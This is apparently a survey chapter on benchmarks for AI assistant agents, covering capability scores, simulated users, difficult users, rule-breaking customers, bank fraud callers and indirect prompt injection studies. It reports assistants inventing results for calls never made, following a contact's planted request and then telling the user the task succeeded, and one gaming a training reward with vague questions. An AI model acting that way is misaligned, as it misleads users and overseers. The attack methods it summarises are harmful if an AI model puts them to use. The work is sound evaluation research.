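An overall score also hides large differences between kinds of task. The table shows Gaia2's results for two models from 2025. It also includes results from *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested two newer models on 128 scenarios covering four of the capabilities. All four models ran in a simple loop that makes one function call at a time.

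| Capability | GPT-5, high reasoning | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching | 79.6% | 59.8% | 84.4% | 75.0% |
| Carrying out a series of actions | 69.2% | 57.9% | 50.0% | 37.5% |
| Noticing ambiguity | 51.9% | 24.2% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Adapting to changes | 40.4% | 38.1% | 28.1% | 37.5% |
| Coping with errors and irrelevant messages | 35.4% | 27.7% | Not tested | Not tested |
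| Working through other agents | 17.9% | 27.9% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Acting on time | 0.0% | 8.1% | 25.0% | 28.1% |

GPT-5 failed every time-sensitive scenario because it reasoned for too long. When Froger and colleagues stopped counting the time models took to generate text, GPT-5 solved 34.4% of these scenarios and Claude Sonnet 4 solved 26.7%. Raising GPT-5's reasoning from the lowest setting to the highest increased its overall score from 18.2% to 42.1%, but lowered its score on time-sensitive scenarios from 5.2% to zero. Part of the newer models' lead on these scenarios may therefore come from speed. Their scores are also less certain, because Feng and colleagues used only about 32 scenarios per capability, which gives a 95% range of up to 17 points either way.

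In a 2026 presentation, Froger and colleagues called searching and carrying out actions "almost already saturated", meaning that models had little room left to improve. This seems premature for scores of 80% and 69%. They also observed that strong models read more before changing anything, and that weak ones tend to give up after a few failed calls.

Caciolai and colleagues found the same order of difficulty in seven newer agents, including ones running on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. Searching was easiest, followed by carrying out actions, adapting to changes and noticing ambiguity. This order was the same in every language, but all seven agents scored 8.8 to 18.4 points lower outside English. The researchers attribute about 55% of this gap to real mistakes by the agents, 35% to faulty translations and 10% to the check. Most benchmarks for assistants are in English, so their scores probably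 overstate how well an assistant would do in Turkish or Japanese.

Tasks that involve more apps are harder too. On MyPCBench, Claude Opus 4.6 fully completed 66% of the one-app tasks and 36% of those with seven or more apps. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate fell from 46% to 14%. GPT-5.5 completed 4.5% of the tasks with seven or more apps, and three smaller models completed none.

These percentages fit a group of 22 tasks, of which GPT-5.5 would have completed one and Claude Opus 4.6 eight. The size of the drop is uncertain because each model attempted each task only once and the 95% confidence interval for eight out of 22 is about 20% to 57%. Every model's score fell, though, so the direction is fairly clear.

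Jang and colleagues classified 884 failures and traced 677 of them to assistants that stopped before the work was done or skipped an app that the task needed. A task with more apps offers more opportunities for both. But if Claude Opus 4.6 had an independent 66% chance of handling each app correctly, it would complete only about 5% of tasks with seven apps. It completes more than that, so an assistant that handles one app well is evidently more likely to handle the others well. The limit of 100 model responses per task may also cause some failures, because Claude Opus 4.6 was still improving when it reached the limit.

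The pattern is similar on phones. In *iOSWorld* (2026), leading models working only from screenshots completed 20% to 29% of the tasks. The two Claude models ranked near the top because of their results on single-app tasks.

### The newest scores

Models have improved greatly on the older benchmarks and still fail about half of the tasks on the newer ones.

| Benchmark | Earlier score | Best recent score |
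|---|---|---|
| WorkBench | 43% (2024) | 97.7%, Claude Fable 5 (2026) |
| AppWorld, hardest set | 30.2%, GPT-4o (model from 2024) | 85.3%, GPT-5.5, on 102 of 417 tasks (2026) |
| Gaia2 | 42.1%, GPT-5, seven capabilities (2025) | 55.5%, DeepSeek V4 Flash, four capabilities (2026) |
| MyPCBench | None | 55.4%, Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) |
| AppWorld-UL | None | 48.6%, Claude Opus 4.7 (2026) |

The Gaia2 row overstates the progress. On the four capabilities that Feng and colleagues tested, neither Gemini 3 Flash (46.9%) nor DeepSeek V4 Flash (44.5%) beat GPT-5's earlier average of 47.3% when run in the simple loop. Both are fast, cheap models, so their scores are weak evidence of how well the best models of 2026 perform. DeepSeek reached 55.5% only in the team's own agent program, where a main agent gives parts of the task to other agents, which can ask for new goals or tools while they work.

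A score therefore measures the combination of a model and an agent program. Feng and colleagues tried eight programs with Gemini 3 Flash, and the average scores on Gaia2 ranged from 18.8% to 53.9%. Mini-SWE, a program designed for software engineering, scored 29.7%, well below the simple loop. On the Princeton leaderboard, four entries that use the same version of GPT-4o range from 18.0% to 30.2%. Caciolai and colleagues ran six models in one program but had to use a different one for the open model Kimi 2.6, because it scored near zero in the first.

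Raising Claude Opus 5.5's reasoning effort from low to medium increased its score on *Argo-Bench* by 17.0 points, and the next two steps together added another 9.9. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Muse Spark 1.3 made 197 and 250 model calls per task, compared with 82 for Claude Opus 5.5, but scored no higher. On AppWorld-UL, too, agents that cost more per task did not reliably do better.

Public leaderboards can lag far behind model releases. In June 2026, GPT-5 was still first on Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard*, and the newest entry dated from September 2025. Meta marks all the scores as self-reported but publishes a record of each run so others can check them.

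## Adding a simulated user who can answer questions

Even an assistant that writes perfect code will fail some requests, because they leave out something only the user knows. Suppose the user wants to cancel lunch with Jill, and two people at the company have that name. If only one of them has a lunch with the user, the assistant can tell from the calendar which Jill the user means. If both do, it has to ask.

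Chen and colleagues describe three situations in which an assistant needs the user. A single request, to return a shirt and buy it in a larger size, can lead to all of them:

- The request is ambiguous. The order history contains several shirts.
- The request is impossible. The larger size is sold out, and the user might accept another size, want a refund or decide to keep the shirt.
- The request needs approval. The larger size is available, but the price has gone up, and the user might not want to pay more.

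The reply can change the task itself, so the assistant can't plan everything in advance.

Testing these situations requires someone to answer the assistant's questions. Paying people to take part in every run would be slow and expensive, and their answers would vary, so researchers simulate the user. They have to decide how much freedom to give it, because a simulated user that follows a strict script can't answer unexpected questions, while one with a lot of freedom may invent facts or approve the wrong purchase, and the assistant then fails because of the simulated user's mistake.

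The table compares five designs, including one from *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) and one from *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the successor to tau-bench.

| Benchmark | What the simulated user works from | What happens when the assistant asks something |
|---|---|---|
| BFCL v3 | Messages written in advance | The next message arrives, whatever the question was |
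| tau-bench | A written goal | A model replies as it sees fit |
| ToolSandbox | A goal, a statement of what the user knows and example dialogues | A model replies within those limits |
| tau2-bench | A goal, known and unknown facts, and a simulated phone | A model replies or first checks the phone |
| AppWorld-UL | A list of questions and answers | A model gives the matching answer or deflects |

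### Messages fixed in advance

The third version of BFCL, a test of how well models call functions, includes conversations in which the user sends several messages. *CAREFUL-Bench* (2026), which modifies this test, describes the procedure. A program sends the first message, waits until the model responds without calling a function, and then sends the next message from its script. Every model receives the same messages in the same order, so the simulated user adds no variation between runs.

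The script sends the same next message no matter what the assistant asks. If the assistant asks which Jill the user means, the next message may be about booking a room. Some BFCL tasks leave out a detail on purpose and supply it in the next message. But the assistant gets that message whether it asked a precise question or merely stopped, so the test can't reward good questions.

A script that answers the assistant's questions can approve actions the user never requested. In *CAREFUL-Bench*, the scripted user can reply up to twice per message. It says yes when the assistant proposes an action and repeats the request when the assistant asks anything else. In a first trial, it also said yes at points where the user had not requested any action. Qwen3-8B, a small model, received 21 of these replies in 12 conversations and did unwanted work. Three of the conversations reached the step limit.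 The script now sends no reply when the user has not requested an action.

### A language model with only a goal

Tau-bench gives its simulated customer much more freedom. Yao and colleagues had GPT-4 play the customer from a short paragraph of instructions. For Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle, the paragraph gives her name and postcode, says what she wants to do with three purchases, and describes her as in debt, sad and very brief. GPT-4 writes the opening message and each reply, and decides when the conversation is over. It sees the instructions and the conversation but not the assistant's function calls, so it has to rely on what the assistant reports.

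The simulated customer's wording varies between runs, so the pass^k score also shows whether an assistant can cope with ordinary variation in how people talk. On the retail tasks, the simulated customer cost $0.23 per conversation, compared with $0.38 for the assistant.

The freedom also makes it hard to tell who caused a failure. In one conversation, the simulated customer approved the exchange of one item without knowing that the shop allows only one exchange per order, and so could not exchange the second item. In another, the customer accepted the lamp the assistant recommended without checking its features, and it was the wrong lamp. Yao and colleagues argue that real customers also vary in knowledge and skill, and that assistants have to cope with this. The argument is convincing for the exchange rule, which few customers would know, but less so for the lamp, because somebody who cared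 about brightness and power supply would probably have checked both before agreeing.

Barres and colleagues measured how often the simulated customer makes mistakes in revised versions of tau-bench's two domains, airline and retail. GPT-4.1 played both the customer and the assistant, and two annotators reviewed each conversation. The customer made at least one error in 47 of 100 airline conversations and 20 of 50 retail conversations. Most errors were harmless, but 13 airline and 6 retail conversations contained one that made the task impossible to complete, such as stating a wish that contradicted the customer's goal. Even a perfect assistant would therefore have scored only about 87%.

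### Telling the user what it knows

A language model that plays the user and is given only a goal tends to make up missing details. In one ToolSandbox task, the user wants to postpone an upcoming reminder to 5 PM tomorrow. When the assistant asked for more details about the reminder, the simulated user replied that it was about a doctor's appointment, which its instructions didn't mention.

Lu and colleagues added two things to the prompt of the simulated user, which ran on GPT-4o. The first is a statement of what the user knows. For this task, it gives the text of the reminder, which is about buying a navy bathing dress, so that the model can recognise whether the assistant has found the right one. It also tells the model not to reveal the text and that the user knows nothing else. The second is an example dialogue in which the user answers a similar question by saying that they have no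 more information.

The team then reviewed 1,032 dialogues for each version of the prompt and counted how often the simulated user invented information and how often it broke its instructions, for instance by starting to act as the assistant.

| Prompt | Invented information | Broke its instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 12.4% | 6.20% |
| Goal and statement of knowledge | 7.75% | 3.88% |
| Goal, statement of knowledge and example dialogues | 6.97% | 0.77% |

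The statement of knowledge accounts for most of the drop in inventions, while the example dialogues did more to keep the model in its role. Inventions remained in about one dialogue in 14, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the errors are not negligible. The rates may be less precise than 1,032 dialogues suggest, because the dialogues cover only 129 tasks, each in eight versions that differ only in the functions and documentation the assistant gets. A rate of 0.77% means eight dialogues, which could all come from the same task.

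The total error rate was close to 8% with each of three different assistants, so the simulated user probably didn't favour any of them. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and newer ones probably follow such instructions better.

### A user with a phone of their own

The simulated users above can only talk, but some problems need the user to do something. An assistant can't take the SIM card out of a user's phone or read a code the user's bank sent them. Barres and colleagues therefore gave the simulated user 30 functions for operating a simulated phone. Half read its settings and half change them.

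In one task, a customer's phone shows no service because airplane mode is on and the SIM card is loose. The conversation goes as follows:

1. The assistant asks the customer to check the phone's connection status.
2. The simulated customer calls a function, which reports that airplane mode is on and the SIM card is invalid. The customer mentions only airplane mode, because the assistant hasn't asked about the SIM card.
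3. The assistant asks the customer to turn airplane mode off. The customer does so, but there is still no signal.
4. The assistant asks about the SIM card and then asks the customer to take it out and put it back. The phone connects.

The check then inspects the phone's state to confirm that it has service. A function supplies the phone's status, so the customer doesn't have to invent it. The prompt also lists what the customer knows and doesn't know, and instructs the model to act only when the assistant asks, one step at a time.

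In 50 of these telecom conversations, the simulated customer made an error in 8 (16%), and 3 of those errors made the task impossible. The overall drop from 40% or more is too large to be chance. The drop in serious errors is less certain because it is only from 6 of 50 conversations in the retail domain to 3 of 50. The domains also differ in ways other than the phone, so some of the improvement may come from simpler requests.

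Guiding the user was itself difficult. In a version of the test where the assistant operated the phone directly, with no user, success rates were 18 percentage points higher for GPT-4.1 and 25 points higher for OpenAI's o4-mini.

### Questions and answers prepared in advance

Chen and colleagues wanted a user who can reply to questions in natural language but has no facts to reveal except the ones the task requires. They started with 34 of AppWorld's task templates, which an assistant can complete without help, and altered each in three ways:

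- To make a request ambiguous, they removed a fact from it or added data that fits it equally well. For example, one request is for kites and sleeping pads for a trip with friends, and the altered version no longer says when the trip is. The assistant has to ask, because the order should arrive in time.
- To make a request impossible, they changed the data so that no program could fulfil it as stated.
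- To make a request need approval, they raised the stakes, for example with a much higher price. The instruction usually tells the assistant when to check with the user.

In each case, the missing fact goes into the knowledge set as a question with its answer. The three alterations, with three tasks each, give 306 tasks. Combining two or three alterations in one task gives another 210, for a total of 516. The combined tasks average 2.5 questions each.

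One of the combined tasks shows how this works. A friend is discussing music with the user by email, and the user has started a reply that lists some favourite songs from memory. The assistant should update the list with all the songs the user has liked on Spotify, keep the format and send the email. The original task becomes impossible to complete without help in two steps:

| Part of the task | Original | Altered |
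|---|---|---|
| Friends discussing music by email | One | Two |
| Liked songs on Spotify | In the user's library | None, because the songs are now in a playlist named "favorite" |
| Knowledge set | Empty | Which friend? Katie. No liked songs? Use the "favorite" playlist. |
| Check | The right songs go to the right friend | The same, and the assistant asked both questions |

An assistant that doesn't ask may send the songs to the wrong friend, or send a list with no songs in it. A careful one notices the two friends and calls the function that messages the user. A language model then writes the reply in three steps:

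1. It compares the question with those in the knowledge set and writes down which one matches.
2. If one matches, it gives the stored answer, possibly in different words. Here, it tells the assistant to write to Katie.
3. If none matches, it deflects with a reply such as "Find/Decide it yourself, ask a different question".

The assistant then finds no liked songs and tells the user, who mentions the playlist. This reply changes the task, but only in the way the developers prepared.

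The score also uses the record of matches to check whether the assistant asked the necessary questions. Ordinary code does the rest of the checking, but the success rate still depends on a language model correctly matching a question about "the two Katies and Toms in your inbox" to the necessary question about which friend to write to.

The knowledge set can also contain questions that the assistant should not ask. In one task, the user wants to be asked for approval of a coffee maker only if it costs more than a certain amount, and the available ones cost less. If the assistant asks anyway, the user replies that there was no need.

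### How much of the difficulty lies in asking

To find out whether assistants fail because of the apps or the conversation, Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 as a code agent under three conditions. In the default condition, it had to ask the simulated user for anything it needed. In the second, its prompt contained the whole knowledge set. In the third, the user refused to reveal anything.

| Kind of task | Default | Told everything at the start | User refuses to answer |
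|---|---|---|---|
| All 516 tasks | 41.8% | 78.1% | 12.8% |
| Ambiguous | 38.2% | 83.3% | 24.5% |
| Impossible as stated | 61.8% | 80.4% | 8.8% |
| Needs approval | 58.8% | 76.5% | 22.6% |
| Two or three of these | 25.7% | 75.2% | 4.3% |

The scores in the last column are low, which confirms that most of the tasks require the user's answers. The assistant scores highest there on ambiguous requests, probably because it can sometimes guess correctly between two possible notes or artists.

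The 36-point gap between the first two columns shows how much harder the tasks are when the assistant has to find out what is missing. The effect is clearest in the combined tasks. GPT-5.5 completed 75% of these when it had all the information, nearly matching its rate on the other tasks, but only 26% when it had to ask.

Only the default score requires the assistant to have asked the questions. This difference probably matters little, since Chen and colleagues found that code agents had asked all the expected questions on the tasks they completed. More importantly, the knowledge set contains the questions as well as the answers. An assistant that reads "You don't have any liked songs" in its prompt no longer has to discover the problem. The gap between the scores therefore includes the difficulty of noticing that something is wrong, as well as of asking about it and using the answer.

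Even with all the answers, GPT-5.5 scored 7 points below its 85.3% on the original tasks. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because some alterations add work and because the assistant has to combine information from two places. The gap could also be partly chance, because the original score comes from only 34 templates.

Assistants' failures suggest that noticing the problem is often the hardest part. Chen and colleagues counted how many of the expected questions each code agent asked. The six models asked 72% to 81% of the questions about impossible requests and 75% to 78% of those about approval, but only 43% to 62% of those about ambiguous requests. An impossible request usually produces a sign, such as an error or an empty list, but an ambiguous one doesn't. If an assistant attaches the first workout note it finds, its program still runs normally.

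These results are worse than they look, because the assistants' prompt included an instruction to ask whenever there were several ways to do a task and no way of choosing between them, along with a worked example. In other failures, the assistant noticed the problem but handled it badly. Some assistants made up the missing fact, or asked so vaguely that the user could not help. Some forgot part of the original request once they had the answer, or asked several questions at once and mixed up the replies.

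### How reliable the replies are

Chen and colleagues read 312 replies that the simulated user gave to GPT-5.5 and judged whether a person with the same knowledge would have answered similarly. They found 4 wrong replies, an error rate of 1.3%. With so few errors, the true rate for replies of this kind could be from about 0.4% to 3%.

This compares well with the 16% to 47% of conversations with errors in tau2-bench, although the measures differ. The 312 replies come from the 306 tasks that need one kind of exchange, about one reply per task, so at most 4 of those conversations contained a wrong reply. The reviewers did not cover the combined tasks, where the simulated user has to distinguish between more answers and errors are more likely. They also judged their own simulator, and they did so with only one assistant. An assistant that asks longer or more confusing questions might cause more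 wrong matches.

The reviewers judged each reply against the knowledge set. A low error rate therefore means that the model stays within that set, not that real users would know the same things or express them as clearly.

### What the control costs

A simulated user with a fixed list of answers is less realistic in several ways. First, it never volunteers information. A real person who hears that the larger shirt is sold out might mention that it is a present and has to arrive by Friday. In AppWorld-UL, the simulated user reveals the deadline only if the developers stored it and the assistant asks.

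Other benchmarks impose the same limit. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) reports a check of 667 of the simulated user's answers to each of two assistants. Details that the assistant had not asked about made up only 1% of what the user revealed to one assistant and 3% of what it revealed to the other.

The simulated user also misremembers or changes their mind only when the developers have planned it. For example, in one task the user wants to return items from recent Amazon orders. When the assistant asks which orders, the user says the last 32, but the account has fewer than 32. If the assistant points this out, the user apologises and says 4. This tests whether the assistant notices a mistake, but every assistant that asks encounters the same mistake at the same point. A real user might also give the wrong address, or decide after the order has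 gone through that they wanted a different colour.

Deflection can also cause an assistant to fail after asking a sensible question. Suppose the shirt is sold out in white, and the stored answer is that the user would accept red, black or navy blue. If the assistant reasonably offers to wait until white is back in stock, the simulated user has no answer to that and may tell it to decide for itself. If it then waits, it fails. Extra questions don't lower the score, though, so a good assistant can try again.

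Requiring the assistant to ask every stored question has a similar drawback. In the music task, an assistant might find the "favorite" playlist without help, conclude that it contains the right songs and email them to Katie after asking only about the friend. The user would probably be satisfied, but the assistant would still fail the test.

Deflection also has the benefit of stopping the assistant from handing its own work back to the user, which is why *MultiVerse* (2026) uses it. Its simulated user holds 268 hidden facts across 199 tasks, such as what time a family dinner should be, and refuses to answer questions about anything else. An assistant therefore can't get an address from the user if it is in the contacts app.

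Without such limits, assistants can learn bad habits. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) describes training an assistant with a cooperative simulated user and rewarding the assistant for the information it obtained. When the assistant asked a vague question, such as whether there was anything else to add, the simulated user revealed the next part of its goal. The assistant learned to ask vague questions repeatedly. This earned high rewards in training but did not work on tasks that need precise questions, so the team switched to a stricter simulated user.

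### Questions the assistant should not need to ask

An assistant that checks every detail with the user could score well on AppWorld-UL and still be annoying. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measures both sides of this problem. It gives an assistant 3,051 events from a fictional iPhone user's past activity and 130 incomplete requests. Each missing fact either can be learned from the history or can be supplied only by the user.

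One request is to book the user's usual restaurant for tomorrow. Past reservations show which restaurant this is, so asking wastes the user's time. But they can't show how many people are coming tomorrow or when the group wants to eat. The simulated user answers only what the assistant asks. Where possible, the team chose answers that differ from the app's default settings, so an assistant that accepts the defaults will usually fail.

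The best of seven models, Claude Opus 5, completed 47.7% of the tasks. It asked for only 44% of the facts it needed from the user, and about a third of its questions were unnecessary or repeated. Kimi K3 asked for 16% of the necessary facts, although three quarters of its questions were useful. When the researchers added a separate stage for asking questions, assistants got more of the facts and completed more tasks, but also asked more needless questions.

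## Simulating difficult and adversarial users

The simulated users described so far want the assistant to succeed. They may leave out a fact or misremember a number, but they are polite and want nothing that the rules forbid. Real users can be vague, angry or dishonest, and a real inbox contains messages from people who may want something different from the user. These situations need separate tests because they call for different responses.

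| Situation | Example | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| A difficult user | A customer changes the subject and loses patience | Complete the task anyway |
| A user who wants a rule broken | A customer demands a refund that the shop's rules exclude | Refuse, and still help with whatever the rules allow |
| A message from a third person | An email in the user's inbox contains instructions for the assistant | Use the email as information and follow only the user |

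With difficult users, researchers count the tasks the assistant completes. In the other two situations, they often count successful attacks, so a lower number is better.

The situations can overlap. *EIBench* (2026) tests how models handle emotional conversations. In one example, an angry customer wants a full refund 35 days after a purchase, although the shop allows refunds only within 14 days, and threatens to leave bad reviews. One model repeated the policy in every reply, and the simulated customer ended up more upset. After training, the model acknowledged the customer's feelings and offered a solution within the policy, which the customer accepted. A check that looks only for a forbidden refund would pass both conversations.

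### Users who are hard to serve

Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, simulated four kinds of difficult behaviour, which they took from marketing research and from records of real conversations with language models:

- **Unavailable services.** The user also wants things the assistant has no function for, such as a window seat when the booking function can't choose seats. A language model adds three such wishes to each user's goal.
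- **Digressing.** The user brings up personal interests that have nothing to do with the task, and complains if the assistant ignores them.
- **Impatience.** The user may get angry when the assistant reports a failure, or when it has all the information but hasn't finished. The chance of an outburst rises each time, and the user stays cynical afterwards.
- **Incomplete messages.** The user writes only a few words, such as "Book train, 2", or sends a message before finishing it.

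A task becomes impossible if a difficult user never states a necessary detail, such as the destination, so the team added safeguards to the simulated customer from tau-bench. They split each goal into separate pieces of information, and a language model tracks which pieces the user has passed on. If the user tries to end the conversation too early, the tracker ensures the assistant still gets the remaining pieces. When a message breaks off, the tracker counts the missing part as unsent. Another model stops the user from leaving while the assistant still has to act or is waiting for a confirmation. After each conversation, GPT-4o-mini checks that the assistant received all the essential information, and the team reruns the conversation if it didn't.

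Shim and colleagues tested five models on 89 tasks from MultiWOZ, a dataset of dialogues about booking restaurants, hotels, taxis and trains, and on 157 tasks from tau-bench. Each model attempted each task four times. The table shows the strongest model's success rates and the average across all five.

| Test | Cooperative | Unavailable services | Digressing | Impatience | Incomplete messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
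| MultiWOZ, GPT-4.1-mini | 92.7% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 90.7% | 88.2% |
| MultiWOZ, average | 61.0% | 54.1% | 46.6% | 55.1% | 49.5% |
| tau-bench, GPT-4.1-mini | 45.5% | 41.7% | 39.5% | 45.1% | 45.4% |
| tau-bench, average | 29.7% | 26.7% | 22.7% | 26.8% | 27.8% |

Digressions did the most harm. Across both tests, models lost an average of 29% of the success rate they had with cooperative users. The models more often failed to book anything or left out a necessary function call. When users asked for unavailable services, some models repeatedly fetched the same documentation, and one more often invented results for calls it had never made. With impatient users, all five models apologised far more often.

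The apologies matter partly because each conversation was limited to 30 steps. Shim and colleagues argue that 30 is enough for every kind of user, but they also attribute some failures to small talk and apologies that used up the steps. An assistant in real use may have more time, although the customer may also end the conversation early.

No single behaviour lowered GPT-4.1-mini's score by more than six points. It did worse when users combined two behaviours, scoring 76% to 86% on MultiWOZ and 34% to 41% on tau-bench. All five models are now old, so these figures are weak evidence about current assistants.

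Training on successful conversations with cooperative users doesn't remove the weakness. After the team trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, this way, it completed 91.6% of MultiWOZ tasks with cooperative users but only 61.2% when users also asked for unavailable services. Adding difficult users to the training data raised the second figure to 85.7% without lowering the first.

The team left out eight tau-bench tasks in which the assistant should transfer the customer to a human. Assistants transferred difficult users far too often, so one that gives up easily would have passed these tasks for the wrong reason.

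### Users who want a rule broken

A customer who wants a rule broken may be pleasant. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025), from IBM, adapts tau-bench to test this situation. For tau-bench's airline, the researchers ran an agent that ignored the company's rules, compared its actions with the correct ones, and inspected the differences by hand. This produced 20 tasks in which the customer wants something forbidden. For the shop, they added a rule that the assistant must verify the customer's identity, which produced another 30.

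An attack succeeds only if the assistant carries out the forbidden action. An assistant that tries to cancel the wrong flight has done its job badly, but the attack has still failed.

Two simulated customers tried to get the assistant to break the company's rules. One is tau-bench's ordinary customer, who requests the forbidden thing without a strategy. The other is a planning customer, for which additional models read the company's rules and plan the conversation. On the airline tasks, with GPT-4o as both customer and assistant, the ordinary customer succeeded in 42.5% of attempts and the planning customer in 70.0%. The planning customer also succeeded more often in 24 of the 25 pairings of five customer models with five assistant models, and equally often in the other. On the shop tasks, it succeeded in only 2.5% of attempts against GPT-4o, but in 31.7% against Qwen2.5 70B.

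Real attackers can try again, so Nakash and colleagues also report the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If c of n attempts at a task succeeded, this is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

The fraction is the share of groups of k attempts in which every attempt failed. A customer who succeeds in two of four attempts scores 0.5 for k = 1 and 0.83 for k = 2. In 85% of the tasks, the planning customer got GPT-4o to break the airline's rules at least once in four attempts. Reminding the assistant of the relevant rules before each reply helped, but with four attempts, more than 80% of the attacks still succeeded, averaged over the five assistants.

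*FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026) simulates a caller who tries to defraud a bank whose assistant can change contact details, unfreeze cards and move money. In some of the 107 tasks, the correct action depends on what happened earlier in the call. For example, the assistant may normally transfer money between a customer's own accounts, but not after the caller has admitted that the money belongs to somebody else.

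Four assistants handled between 49.5% (gpt-oss-120b) and 64.5% (Gemini 3.6 Flash) of the tasks safely. They did worst when callers wanted to move other people's money through an account, handling one or two of nine such tasks safely. Gemini scored 64.5% when it was given the relevant bank rules, but 51.0% when it had to find them among 698 documents.

These are early results from one attempt per task. The remaining 35% to 50% were not all successful frauds, because an assistant can also fail by missing the warning signs or by giving the wrong reason when it hands the case to a colleague. However, the grader was a language model that read only the transcripts and did not check the bank's database, so it may have missed harmful actions.

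Some tests use prepared messages instead of a simulated customer. Zhang (2025), in *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, sent five models 100 such messages from customers seeking unfair benefits in ten kinds of service. Airline support was the easiest to exploit. This design makes models easy to compare, but each model replied only once, so the customer could not respond to a refusal. The models also had no functions to call, so they could promise a refund but not issue one.

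### Messages from other people

An assistant that reads the user's email also reads whatever other people have written there. Security researchers use the term "indirect prompt injection" for instructions hidden in such material. These are hard to handle because a language model receives the user's request and the contents of the inbox as text in the same context, and has to work out whose instructions to follow.

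*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Dipta, 2026) adds messages that could divert an assistant from its task to AppWorld's simulated email, texts and payments. It uses 618 AppWorld tasks and keeps each task's instruction and correct outcome the same in every version. In one task, the user wants to change a password to one they have chosen, and a contact emails to suggest a different one. Other versions contain text that tells whoever reads it to do something unrelated. The paper also tests a request that needs changes in an app the task doesn't use and an error that leaves it unclear whether an action went through, neither of which involves hostile instructions as such.

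The table shows success rates for four of the 16 models.

| Model | Nothing added | Request from a contact | Injected text | All four problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 96.6% | 45.6% | 93.7% | 56.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 32.8% | 80.2% | 29.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 92.4% | 24.9% | 85.4% | 27.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 90.8% | 66.7% | 90.7% | 72.5% |
| Average of 16 models | 69.5% | 37.7% | 62.8% | 31.3% |

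A plain request from somebody the user knows did far more damage than injected text. Lia and Dipta measure the cost of a problem as

cost = 1 − (success rate with the problem) / (success rate without it)

On average, a contact's request reduced the number of successes by 42.2%, and injected text reduced it by 9.7%. When all four problems were present, models that read the contact's request followed it 46% of the time. They were about as likely to follow requests involving money or passwords as requests for changes they could easily undo. In about half of the runs where the assistant read such a request, it followed the request and told the user that the task had succeeded.

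The design probably makes the contact's request harder to resist than it would be in real use. In 195 of the 206 scenarios behind the tasks, an added sentence tells the assistant to read the user's texts or emails, which could suggest that the messages matter. The assistant's instructions also forbid it to ask anyone for confirmation, although it is usually sensible to check with the user when a friend suggests a different password or recipient. A simulated user like the one in AppWorld-UL would make this possible, which might change the results considerably. Still, the instructions tell the assistant to do only what the user explicitly asks for, so following the contact's request is a mistake.

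The effect of injected text also depends on how it arrives. It eliminated 3.6% of successes when it came in an email and 24.3% when it came in a text message. *LivePI* (2026) similarly found that planted instructions succeeded in 2% to 20% of email cases, depending on the model, while those in group chats worked on every model.

### Why an attack rate is a lower bound

If a language model can get an assistant to break a rule, a person with the same access can copy its method and may well find a better one. A simulated attacker's success rate is therefore a lower bound on what real attackers can achieve, and the gap depends on how much effort went into the simulated attack. Against the same GPT-4o assistant, simulated customers that planned their attacks succeeded in 42.5% to 70.0% of attempts, depending on which model played them.

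A small change in the setup can also make a vulnerable model look safe. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) used AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated email, chat, banking and travel bookings. They placed identical hostile text either in a function's output or in its description. Attacks on Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 8.8% of the time when the text was in the output and 74.6% when it was in the description. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 54.9% and 6.8%. Of the 78 pairs of models, 35 changed order depending on where the text was placed, so a ranking from one kind of attack is a poor guide to which model is safer overall. However, testing only function outputs was not badly misleading for most models, as it understated the higher of the two risks by a median of 1.4 percentage points.

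The lower bound holds only if real attackers know as much as the simulated ones. The planning customers could read the airline's complete rules, which a company might keep private. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that gave people even more information. The 464 participants could see the conversation in advance and knew which action they had to trigger, so the researchers call their results an upper bound for attacks that get one turn.

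The participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and successes kept accumulating at a roughly constant rate. If each attempt has an independent chance p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At 0.5%, somebody who makes 200 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, so a low rate offers little protection against somebody who can keep trying.

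None of these figures estimates how often attacks happen. Even if 70% of customers who want a rule broken succeed, violations could still be rare if nearly all customers are honest. The 70% rate is also uncertain, because Nakash and colleagues used only 20 airline tasks.

### Polite models make poor attackers

Developers train most language models to be helpful and harmless, and *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) uses the term "benevolence bias" for these models' tendency to simulate overly cooperative users. Telling a model to be difficult doesn't fully solve this. When Shim and colleagues only described two difficult behaviours in the prompt, GPT-4.1-mini still completed 85% to 92% of the MultiWOZ tasks. With the separate modules that produce digressions, outbursts and broken-off messages, it completed 76% to 86%. Nine annotators preferred the version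 with modules in about 70% of comparisons.

Playing a criminal is harder still for these models. Models with strong safety training, such as Claude Fable 5, often declined to play a fraudulent caller, so Pai and Xian used the small model GPT-5.4 Nano. If the attacker refuses to attack, the assistant passes without being tested. They also ran each scenario with this model and checked by hand that the caller attempted the fraud. This solves the problem of refusals, but a small model is unlikely to be as inventive as a professional fraudster.

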